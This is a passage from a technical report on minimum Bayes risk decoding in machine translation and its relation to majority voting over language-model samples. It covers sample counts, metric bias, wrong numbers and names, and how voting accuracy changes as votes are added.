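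Freitag and colleagues also tried *quality estimation* (QE) reranking, which helps separate the effect of consensus from that of a better metric. In QE reranking, a neural metric scores each sample against the source sentence alone and ignores the other samples. On a scale from 0 to 6, translators gave beam search 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT 4.67, but the two QE rerankers got only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the translations the rerankers selected were unrelated to the source sentence. A sample that the metric overrates can win under QE reranking, but under MBR decoding it would also have to resemble the other samples. QE metrics have improved since, so the gap may not hold for current ones, but the reason for it is a good argument for consensus.

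In the same study, MBR decoding worsened the translations of a weaker model with 93 million parameters. The translators' rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55, even though the score on BLEURT, the metric used to choose the translations, rose slightly from 69.7 to 70.5.

### Which samples, and how many?

Each sample serves as both a candidate and a pseudo-reference. The candidates need to include at least one excellent translation, and bad ones do little harm. The pseudo-references, however, need to represent the distribution, because the algorithm averages over them.

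Eikema and Aziz therefore used separate pools for candidates and pseudo-references. They found that top-p samples and beam search outputs gave distorted estimates of expected utility, so they kept plain samples as pseudo-references. But they could take candidates from any source, including beam search, and use MBR decoding to filter out the odd ones.

Supplying candidates seems to be more demanding than supplying pseudo-references. Freitag and colleagues tried their large and small models in each role and scored the output with BLEURT. Using the large model for both roles gave 79.0. Taking candidates from the large model and pseudo-references from the small one gave 76.2, and swapping the roles gave 73.0. They could also cut the number of pseudo-references from 1,000 to five and still beat beam search by a wide margin.

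Researchers have not settled on one way to sample. Many now use epsilon sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5% or 2%. This removes implausible tokens but introduces some bias. Others instead raise the temperature to 1.2 to get more variety.

The right number of samples depends on the task and even on the sentence. In Freitag and colleagues' experiments, eight samples were enough to beat beam search on BLEURT when translating English into German, and 13 were enough for German into English. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, kept 64 candidates and varied the number of plain samples used as pseudo-references. For German translation, the COMET score rose from 85.7 with four pseudo-references to 85.9 with eight and stayed there up to 64. For captions of unfamiliar images, scored on a different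 metric, the score kept rising, from 42.9 with four to 48.6 with 64.

Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English sentences and measured how quickly each translation improved. For one of their four models, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the other sentences were still improving. The best sign that more samples would help was disagreement in meaning among those already drawn. They used COMET both to choose and to grade the MBR translations, so human readers might not notice some of these gains.

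### Comparing everything with everything

Scoring every sample against every other takes *N*² calls to the utility function. With 1,000 samples and a neural metric, translating one sentence takes a million runs of a neural network. Several methods reduce this number.

The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to use fewer pseudo-references than candidates. When Eikema and Aziz used the same 405 samples as candidates and pseudo-references, they needed 164,025 comparisons. With 1,005 candidates and 100 pseudo-references, they needed 100,500 and got better translations. They also proposed a two-stage search, in which a fast metric such as word overlap selects a shortlist and a slower metric chooses from it. Other methods drop candidates as soon as they are unlikely to be chosen.

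Another method merges the pseudo-references before comparing anything. Some utility functions turn each string into a list of numbers, an embedding *a*, and multiply the two embeddings together. In that case

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a(h)\cdot a(y_j) \;=\; a(h)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a(y_j)\right)$$

The right-hand side requires one comparison per candidate, with the average embedding, so the number of comparisons falls from *N*² to *N*. The shortcut is only an approximation for metrics that process the two embeddings in a more complicated way.

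With large language models, though, the comparisons may no longer take the most time. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, measured the total time to generate 512 samples and choose among them. On the 2024 test set of WMT, the main annual machine translation conference, two earlier methods for reducing the comparisons made the whole process only 2% to 5% faster, because generating the samples took most of the time.

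Chen and colleagues' method generates eight samples at a time and stops when the best average utility has changed by no more than 0.001 over several batches. With that window set to eight batches, it ran 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast as the full procedure, and most metric scores were statistically equivalent. At that setting it can't stop before 64 samples, so MBR decoding still takes far more computation than producing one translation.

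### What more samples cannot fix

The student in the earlier example wanted to score well against references that a human might have written, but the algorithm compares each candidate with text the model might generate. It therefore works well only to the extent that the model's text resembles those human references.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put this into a formula. They define *regret* as the expected utility of the best possible output minus that of the output the algorithm picks, with both measured against human references. With *n* samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

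$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n} \;+\; 2W$$

The first two terms measure sampling error, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the utility function's embeddings. For large *n* the first term dominates, and halving it takes four times as many samples, which fits the diminishing returns in experiments. In the last term, *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions, which is roughly how much probability has to be moved, and how far, to make one match the other. This term does not depend on *n*, so drawing more samples only brings the algorithm closer to the model's consensus. Whether that is also the human consensus depends on the model.

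The result explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts actual performance. It assumes a utility function that multiplies embeddings, which excludes COMET and several other leading translation metrics. The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything at most practical sample sizes. Regret can't exceed 1 on the scale Ichihara and colleagues use, but with 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size, the bound's second term alone stays above 1 until *n* passes about 2,570.

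Kamigaito and colleagues explain why averaging helps in the first place. Suppose humans would give a candidate a quality score of *û*. Each pseudo-reference *j* leads the utility function to a score *u*ⱼ, and the average of those scores is *ū*. Then

$$(\hat{u}-\bar{u})^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(\hat{u}-u_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(\bar{u}-u_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

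The squared error of the average score equals the average squared error of the individual scores (called bias in this decomposition) minus their variance (diversity). If the human score is 0.7 and two pseudo-references give 0.5 and 0.9, bias and diversity are both 0.04, and the error is zero because the two mistakes cancel. If both give 0.5, bias is still 0.04 but diversity is zero, so the squared error is 0.04.

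However, greater diversity can come with greater bias. With scores of 0.3 and 0.7, diversity is again 0.04, but bias has doubled to 0.08, and the error is no smaller than when both pseudo-references gave 0.5. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that bias and diversity share a common component, which makes it hard to raise one without raising the other. This may be why no sampling method works best in every case. In their experiments, plain samples usually had the highest bias but sometimes gave the best results because they were diverse.

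They tested the decomposition on six datasets for translation, summarization and image captioning. They used automatic scores against human references because human ratings for every candidate would have been too expensive. Settings with a lower estimated error tended to perform better, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation was 0.46 for high diversity and 0.32 for low bias. But there was almost no relationship on one of the captioning datasets, so although the equation is true by algebra, it is only a rough guide to which settings will work.

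### MBR decoding in 2025 and 2026

According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the top systems in recent WMT translation competitions rerank candidates, mostly with MBR decoding, quality estimation (QE) or variants of them. Some rerank while translating, while others rerank beforehand to build training data, so that a model can learn from the selected translations without generating hundreds of samples each time someone uses it.

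The choice of utility function has become a more serious problem as translations have improved. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics for all but one language pair, yet did considerably worse with human raters. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. These results show how far automatic scores can depart from human judgment. The shared task did not test MBR decoding, but MBR decoding relies on such scores to choose its output. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, states that xCOMET and MetricX, two of the strongest learned metrics, no longer track human ratings well. Its evaluation uses a large language model as the judge.

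Some teams now also use language models to choose among the candidate translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a round-robin tournament in which language models compare the candidates two at a time and vote for the better one. On the previous year's data, this clearly beat scoring each candidate separately. Like MBR decoding, the tournament compares candidates with each other, but it judges them on quality rather than similarity, so a translation unlike all the others can win.

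For some current models, the original method may offer little improvement in average quality. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) tested MBR decoding, with 32 samples and chrF as the utility function, in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. With Qwen models, it performed about as well as greedy decoding but required much more computation, so the final system does not use it. However, without the component that controls when the system emits text, MBR decoding remained stable, while greedy decoding and beam search produced runaway output that made the translation fail.

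## Did consensus make translations more faithful to their source?

Translation is a good test of whether consensus removes false content, because the source sentence determines what the output should mean. Consensus removes many outputs unrelated to the source. It is much less reliable at removing small errors, such as a wrong year, and with some utility functions it makes them more common.

### Copies and hallucinations

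Translation systems sometimes copy the source sentence instead of translating it, or hallucinate, which here means producing fluent text unrelated to the source. Beam search can return such an output if it is probable enough. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) predicted that minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding would usually reject it, because it looks nothing like the model's other samples.

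To test whether MBR decoding copies the source less often than beam search, researchers added untranslated source sentences to the training data as if they were translations. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search returned a copy about half the time. MBR decoding, with 100 samples and character overlap as the utility function, did so less than 10% of the time.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10 of 100 samples are copies and the other 90 are translations, which score 0.4 against each other on average. A copy matches the other copies perfectly and the translations not at all, so its average utility is 0.10, while a translation's is about 0.37. Beam search can still choose the copy, because the translations split their probability among many wordings. With these numbers, MBR decoding would start choosing copies once they made up about 29%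 of the samples. In the experiments, MBR decoding had a large advantage when copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, reaching more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic into German. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the setting is artificial, since copies are easy to filter out of training data.

In a test for hallucinations, a German–English system trained on medical text translated four unfamiliar kinds of text: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. MBR decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search or single samples, and it scored higher than beam search on two of the four. On familiar text, it scored close to beam search but not higher.

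They counted an output as a hallucination if its chrF2 score against the human translation was below 0.01. chrF2 measures shared character sequences, including single letters, on a scale from 0 to 1, so even two unrelated English sentences usually score above 0.01. The test therefore catches only the most extreme failures, and a translation that was right except for its date would score far above the threshold.

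Two milder distortions remained. One was in length, which depended on the utility function. From German into French, the human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and beam search 19.6. MBR decoding averaged 20.9 with a version of chrF that rewards covering the whole reference, and 18.0 with a version that penalizes adding anything the reference lacks. Averaging the two directions of comparison still produced translations that were too short.

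The other distortion was that MBR decoding overused common words, though less than beam search did. Samples used common and rare words about as often as the training data did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it matches few of the others. This could make translations less faithful, since names and technical terms are often rare.

### How a wrong year can win

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used MBR decoding to look for flaws in the neural metric COMET. The study drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English, then chose among the same samples with different utility functions. With COMET, some of the chosen translations had numbers or names that matched neither the source nor the reference, even though most of the samples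 had them right. The earlier example of the musician who left his band in 1970 comes from this study, where MBR decoding with COMET changed the year to 1980. In another sentence, the name of the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene".

To see how common this was, they compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a human translation. The F1 scores below combine the share of the translation's numbers or names that are correct with the share of the expected ones that it contains.

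| F1 (%) | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with COMET 2020, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

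Automatic matching makes mistakes, such as rejecting "15:00" as a translation of "3 pm", and even a second human translation scored only 73.7% and 77.7% on names. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked every apparent number error in the MBR translations by hand. The genuine error rate was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The false alarm rate was around 3% with each utility function, so false alarms don't explain the difference.

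Beam search did better than every version of MBR decoding in the table, including those that used BLEU and chrF++. Some of that gap probably comes from the samples that MBR selects from, which are often worse than beam search outputs. The samples can't have caused the gap between COMET and the simpler metrics, because MBR selected from the same samples with every metric.

In the next experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail in a human translation and measured how far its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. The score fell by an average of 0.037 when they changed a number and 0.068 when they changed a name, but by 0.232 when they made the same kinds of change to an ordinary noun. Replacing the whole sentence with a different human translation moved the score by 0.111 on average, up or down. Ordinary differences in wording can therefore easily change the score more than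 a wrong number does.

Suppose that 90 of 100 samples give the right year and 10 give the wrong one. The best-worded sample with the right year has an average utility of 0.50. A sample with the wrong year has slightly better wording, which would give it 0.55, but the wrong year lowers this by 0.04 to 0.51. Consensus decoding therefore selects it, although 90 samples contradict it.

If a utility function gives years no weight, and wording and year are unrelated, the winner has the wrong year 10% of the time, the same as a single random sample. Drawing more samples doesn't help. A simple vote on the year would almost never get it wrong, but MBR decoding finds a consensus only on what its utility function measures.

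COMET had passed an easier test the year before. In the 2021 WMT metrics competition, it usually scored a correct human translation higher than the same translation with a number changed. Even a tiny penalty for the wrong number is enough to pass that test, because nothing else differs. MBR decoding chooses between candidates that differ in many ways, so the size of the penalty matters.

Poor samples were only part of the problem. When Amrhein and Sennrich compared altered translations with two human references, number errors lowered the score more than they had with samples (by 0.068), but noun errors still lowered it about five times as much (by 0.360).

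They then tried to repair COMET. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to its 640,000 training examples, and gave the altered translations lower quality ratings. This raised all four F1 scores, as the last row of the table shows, but three stayed below those for chrF++. They suspect that COMET's pretrained language model represents different numbers and rare names too similarly for extra training to separate them fully. The study covers one language pair and a fairly small translation model, so its error rates may not carry over to current systems.

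### Better scores, worse accuracy

MBR decoding selects translations that score well on a metric, including those that score well because of the metric's mistakes. The score therefore rises by more than the quality does, a problem called *metric bias*. Grading the output with a different metric may not remove the bias, because metrics trained on similar data can share the same mistakes. Because of this problem, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favor systems that use MBR decoding or quality estimation.

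Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested the safeguard with human raters in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 sample translations per sentence for six language pairs, including English–German and English–Hausa. Raters marked errors in the translations of 400 source passages per pair, and the same person judged all the translations of a passage.

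MBR decoding with a single neural metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. From Chinese into English, the raters scored MBR with MetricX significantly worse, although xCOMET, a separate neural metric, scored it significantly better. By contrast, Freitag and colleagues had earlier found that human raters preferred MBR with BLEURT to beam search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came largely from fluency and style. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and the raters scored them above the human references, so MBR had less to improve and the metric's mistakes mattered more.

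Accuracy, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness, got worse for most language pairs. In Chinese user reviews, MBR with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. But in English–German user reviews, the accuracy error score fell from 2.32 to 0.89.

In one Chinese sentence, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX and with xCOMET chose the same fluent translation, which said instead that the seller didn't have the item in stock. The greedy translation was clumsier but had no accuracy errors. Kovacs and colleagues point out that MetricX, used this way, compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, not the source, so it will favor a hallucination that many samples share. That can't fully explain the error,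 because xCOMET normally takes the source as input too.

### Remedies

The best-tested remedy is to use several metrics at once. In Kovacs and colleagues' version, each metric ranks all 128 samples, and the program returns the sample with the best average rank. This reduces the influence of a mistake peculiar to one metric. The best combination they gave to raters mixed neural metrics with simple overlap metrics such as chrF. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and was the best system tested in five of the six language pairs.

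That is a clear gain in quality, but the gain in faithfulness is less certain. For Chinese, the combination's accuracy error score was slightly worse than greedy decoding's on news (3.21 against 3.03) and user reviews (1.35 against 1.23), but better on manuals (0.96 against 1.38). Only one person rated each translation, so small differences like these could easily be noise.

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) keep a single metric and try to remove noise from its scores. Their method finds the strongest patterns in the table of scores for candidates against pseudo-references, discards the rest as noise, and averages each candidate's scores as usual. With BLEURT as the utility function, keeping only the strongest pattern raised the average of five other metrics by 0.21 standard deviations. With COMET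 the gain was close to zero, and with BLEU the average fell.

The examples from Soetedjo and colleagues include both better and worse translations. Ordinary MBR decoding with COMET turned "My water heater is set pretty low" into a German sentence about the water temperature being low, while using the cleaned-up scores produced a translation much closer to the reference. With BLEU, using the cleaned-up scores turned a question about paying "duties or customs" into one about paying "duties or duties". The researchers used only automatic metrics, so their averages can't establish whether the translations became more faithful. The method also can't supply information that the metric never captured. If COMET scores hardly differ between translations that say 1970 and 1980, they won't contain a strong pattern that separates the two.

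*Noisy-channel MBR*, the method of Sakai and colleagues, changes how the comparisons count. It rescales the utility scores so that they behave like probabilities and gives each candidate *h* the score

$$\sum_{r} P(r \mid h)^{\alpha}\, P(h)^{\beta}\, P(h \mid r)^{\gamma}\, P(r)^{\delta}$$

where *r* runs over the pseudo-references. The two conditional terms compare candidate and pseudo-reference in each direction, and the other two express how plausible each is overall. Setting α and β to 0 and γ and δ to 1 gives ordinary MBR decoding.

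Sakai and colleagues tried nine values for each weight. More weight on *P*(*r* | *h*) lowered the results with BLEU and chrF but usually raised them with BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. When they applied the best weights from the 2022 English–German test set to the 2023 set, chrF rose only from 50.05 to 50.18. They did not count hallucinations or wrong numbers and names, so the study isn't evidence of better faithfulness.

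Replacing the similarity metric may help more. Wu and colleagues report that their tournament, which language models judge, agrees with human judgments much better than standard quality-based selection does. It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from catching factual errors.

### Do newer metrics catch wrong numbers and names?

Newer metrics do much better on simple tests. *xCOMET* (2023), which introduced the metric of that name, describes a test on Chinese-to-English and Hebrew-to-English translations in which the metric had found no errors. After a program swapped a number in the translation, the two versions of xCOMET still found no error in 0% to 3% of cases. After it swapped a name, they found no error in 4% to 10%. The paper concludes that COMET's earlier weakness "seems to now have been addressed successfully".

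However, detecting an error in isolation is easier than choosing between candidates. For this reason, *ACES* (2022), a collection of difficult cases for translation metrics, includes a graded test. At the harder levels, the wording of the correct translation differs more from the reference, while the translation with the wrong number or name resembles it more closely. These levels are closer to the case in which a wrong year beat a right one.

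Some metrics also have trouble detecting other errors of meaning. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports that xCOMET and MetricX reliably penalized mistranslated words, while COMET, chrF and BLEU did not. But every metric tested missed some kinds of error.

The most recent evidence on names comes from Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*. They kept the translation fixed and swapped names in the reference. The corrupted reference corresponds to a bad pseudo-reference in MBR decoding. In passages with few names to swap, the translation scored higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one in 38% of cases with xCOMET and 30% with MetricX.

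Those figures may overstate the weakness. In the same test, chrF scores rose by 43 points on average, but changing a name alone could hardly raise chrF, which measures shared characters. The corrupted references, which a language model wrote, were therefore probably closer to the translations in their other wording. If so, similar wording often outweighed the wrong name, even with the newer metrics. The same conflict arises in MBR decoding, but Kim and colleagues did not test MBR decoding, and they tested names rather than numbers.

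Some models still make number errors often enough to matter. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on Chinese and English business text and found error rates of up to 20% for numbers with large units such as "million" and "billion", even with Llama 3.1 8B. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands rather than thousands, so a model may well make the same conversion error in most of its samples. Consensus decoding would then favor the wrong number, even if its utility function compared numbers perfectly.

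## How is majority voting related to minimum Bayes risk decoding?

A translation can closely match the others in wording and still give the wrong year. When a question has one short answer, a program can avoid this problem by comparing only the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for reasoning problems. The method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with a very simple utility function.

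### Self-consistency, step by step

1. The program gives the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, so that the model also reasons before it answers. This is chain-of-thought prompting.
2. It samples several outputs for the question. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. It extracts the final answer from each output. The worked examples end with "The answer is", so for arithmetic the program takes the first number after those words.
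4. It ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer.

One test question describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25, the correct answer. Majority voting relies on different lines of correct reasoning reaching the same answer.

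The original gains over greedy decoding were large. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and LaMDA, an older Google model, had 137 billion.

| Accuracy (%) | PaLM, greedy | PaLM, 40 votes | LaMDA, greedy | LaMDA, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8 | 48.3 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts needed) | 75.3 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
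| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 55.1 | 59.8 |

These models are far behind current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Voting also did little for a model that could hardly do the task. It raised the 20-billion-parameter UL2 from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and UL2 scored zero with or without voting on a task that involved joining the last letters of four words.

UL2 also showed the beam search curse on AQuA, where widening the beam from one to ten lowered its accuracy from 23.6% to 16.1%. Voting among ten samples instead of using one raised accuracy from 19.7% to 25.3%. Part of this gain only made up for sampling, since a single sample was less accurate than greedy decoding.

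### From similarity to counting

Wang and colleagues mention MBR decoding as earlier work but don't derive their method from it. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, supplied the derivation. Let ans(*y*) be the final answer extracted from output *y*, and define the utility function as

$$u(h, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(h) = \mathrm{ans}(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

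MBR decoding scores a candidate *h* by its average utility against the *N* samples, which is now

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, y_j) = \frac{\text{number of samples with the same answer as } h}{N}$$

A candidate's average utility is the vote share of its answer, so candidates that give the most common answer score highest. In the earlier example about Australia, each of the six replies that name Canberra scores 0.6, the three that name Sydney score 0.3, and the one that names Melbourne scores 0.1. The program can return any of the six. It can also count the answers instead of comparing every pair of samples, because the result is the same.

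*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) also interprets the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as MBR decoding with exact matching of answers.

In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, UL2 scored 25.3% on AQuA with a vote among ten samples and 21.2% with a vote among ten beam search outputs. The derivation helps to explain this difference, because MBR decoding needs pseudo-references that represent the model's distribution, and beam search outputs don't.

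Majority voting assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad. Suppose five samples estimate a town's population at 10,000, 10,000, 17,000, 18,000 and 19,000. A vote returns 10,000. If small errors are better than large ones, 17,000 is the better choice because it is closer to the samples on average. MBR decoding would choose it if the utility function rewarded closeness.

### Two different modes

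This seems to contradict the case for MBR decoding, which researchers revived for neural translation to avoid the mode. Voting looks for a mode too. But the mode that Eikema and Aziz warned against is the most probable *string*, while voting looks for the most probable *answer*. An answer's probability is the sum over all the strings that lead to it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s\,:\,\mathrm{ans}(s) = a} P(s \mid x)$$

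*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) defines the answer distribution this way and shows that its mode is the best choice when only an exact match counts. The two modes can differ, as in this invented example.

| Output | Probability of each string | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, in four wordings | 0.15 | **0.60** |
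| A wrong answer, in one wording | **0.25** | 0.25 |
| Three other wrong answers, in one wording each | 0.05 | 0.05 each |

Perfect MAP decoding would return the most probable string every time, even though it is wrong, whereas a vote among enough samples would almost always return the most probable answer, which is right. The wrong string is the most probable for the same reason that an empty translation can be.

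Adding up the probabilities of an answer's wordings doesn't in itself favor the truth. If the wrong answer instead had four wordings and the right one had a single wording with probability 0.25, MAP decoding would pick the right answer and the vote would pick the wrong one.

The utility functions used in translation do something similar, but they give partial credit for similar strings. Bertsch and colleagues describe this as searching for the mode of some feature of the text, such as its word counts, instead of the mode of the strings. Exact matching uses the answer as the feature and ignores the rest of the text.

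The result therefore depends on whether the program counts equivalent answers as the same. If it counted the four wordings in the table as four different answers, it would return the wrong answer. "1/2" and "0.5" can also split a vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had to exclude responses that matched none of the options on a multiple-choice test, because otherwise one model appeared to give 20 different answers to questions with four options.

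### What more votes do

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sample is right with probability 0.6. A majority of five is right when three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same sum gives 0.32. With 101 votes, the two figures become 0.98 and 0.02.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, assumes that jurors choose between two verdicts, that each is right with the same probability, and that they vote independently, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each juror's probability of being right is above one half, a larger jury's majority is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows, whereas it approaches 0 if each juror's probability is below one half.

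With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with well under half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.30 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.10. A single sample is probably wrong, but with enough votes the right answer almost always wins. If one wrong answer had probability 0.35 instead, the right answer would lose.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found that such wins can be common. They analyzed 256 outputs per question from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on the 500 problems in MATH500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the vote was right on 45% of questions. The right answer had more than half of the votes on only 20% of questions, so more than half of the vote's successes came from questions on which most samples were wrong. At least one of the 256 samples was right on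 88% of questions, so on nearly half of the test the model produced the right answer but the vote didn't choose it.

Drawing more samples would not have closed that gap, because accuracy had levelled off by about 64 votes. With enough votes, the winner is almost certain to be the model's most probable answer, so accuracy on a test approaches the fraction of questions on which that answer is right.

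The speed depends on how far the top answer is ahead of the second. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* proves a bound on it. If there are *m* possible answers and the most probable one leads the next by γ, then *K* independent votes return it with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, the lead is 0.2, and the bound guarantees that a majority of 150 votes will pick the more probable answer at least 95% of the time. An exact calculation shows that about 65 votes are enough. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the votes needed. Most questions in practice aren't that close, and Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples gave most of the benefit.

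### Independent samples, shared errors

Whether samples from a language model violate Condorcet's independence assumption depends on what we hold fixed. They seem to violate it because they all come from one model and share its misconceptions.

Samples for a given question are independent because the program draws each one separately from the same distribution. If the model names Sydney with probability 0.3, that probability is still 0.3 on the second draw, whatever came up on the first. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five separate runs on the same questions. After accounting for each question's difficulty, the correlation between samples for the same question was about 0.0007.

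Across a whole test, the samples are strongly correlated, at about 0.40 in the same data. If the first sample is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the second is more likely to be wrong too. The draws for any one question are still independent, and a misconception affects the vote through the model's probability for the wrong answer.

For this reason, average accuracy doesn't determine the effect of voting. Suppose two models each have 60% accuracy on two-option questions from a single sample. The first is right with probability 0.6 on every question, while the second is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. With unlimited votes, the first model reaches 100% accuracy and the second falls to 50%. According to *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), voting accuracy on two-option questions approaches the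 share of questions on which one sample is right more than half the time, counting questions where it is right exactly half the time as half.

A similar distinction complicates a result from Kamigaito and colleagues, whose work on bias and diversity also covers other ways of combining samples. They prove that extra samples don't guarantee an improvement in general, but that if the samples are independent given the *correct output*, the bounds on the error can only fall as samples are added, by less each time. They call this condition natural because programs generate samples independently. However, those samples are independent given the *question*, not necessarily given the correct output. Questions with the same correct answer can differ in difficulty, and when they do, the samples' errors are still correlated.

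The correlation across questions also limits how precisely repeated sampling can measure a model. By Bay and Yearick's formula, *n* samples per question with correlation ρ estimate average accuracy on a benchmark as precisely as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.4, that number stays below 2.5 even with 10,000 samples per question, so adding questions is a better way to get a more precise score. This limit applies to estimating accuracy, and doesn't mean that a vote over 10,000 samples is equivalent to a vote over 2.5 independent ones.

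### When more votes lower the score

On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise with the first few votes and then fall. Chen, Davis and colleagues observed this with GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice tests in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). In one test, the model had to judge whether the evidence for a claim was supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient. On one claim, a single sample was right 67% of the time, so more votes helped. On another, a single sample was right 34% of the time and gave a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so more votes made that wrong answer more likely to win.

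They explain the curve with a simple model that has two kinds of question and two possible answers. In the version below, 60% of questions are easy and 40% are hard. A single sample is right 85% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones.

| Votes | Easy questions right (%) | Hard questions right (%) | All questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 35.2 | 70.4 |
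| 5 | 97.3 | 31.7 | **71.1** |
| 11 | 99.7 | 24.7 | 69.7 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 15.4 | 66.2 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 60.8 |

A few votes settle the easy questions because the chance that a sampled answer is correct is far from 50%. For the hard questions, that chance is close to 50%, so accuracy on them falls slowly and keeps falling after accuracy on the easy ones has stopped rising. If the hard questions were further from 50% than the easy ones, overall accuracy could fall first and then recover.

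With a share α of easy questions, and single-sample accuracies of *p*₁ on easy questions and *p*₂ on hard ones, a curve that rises and then falls peaks at about

$$K^{*} = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

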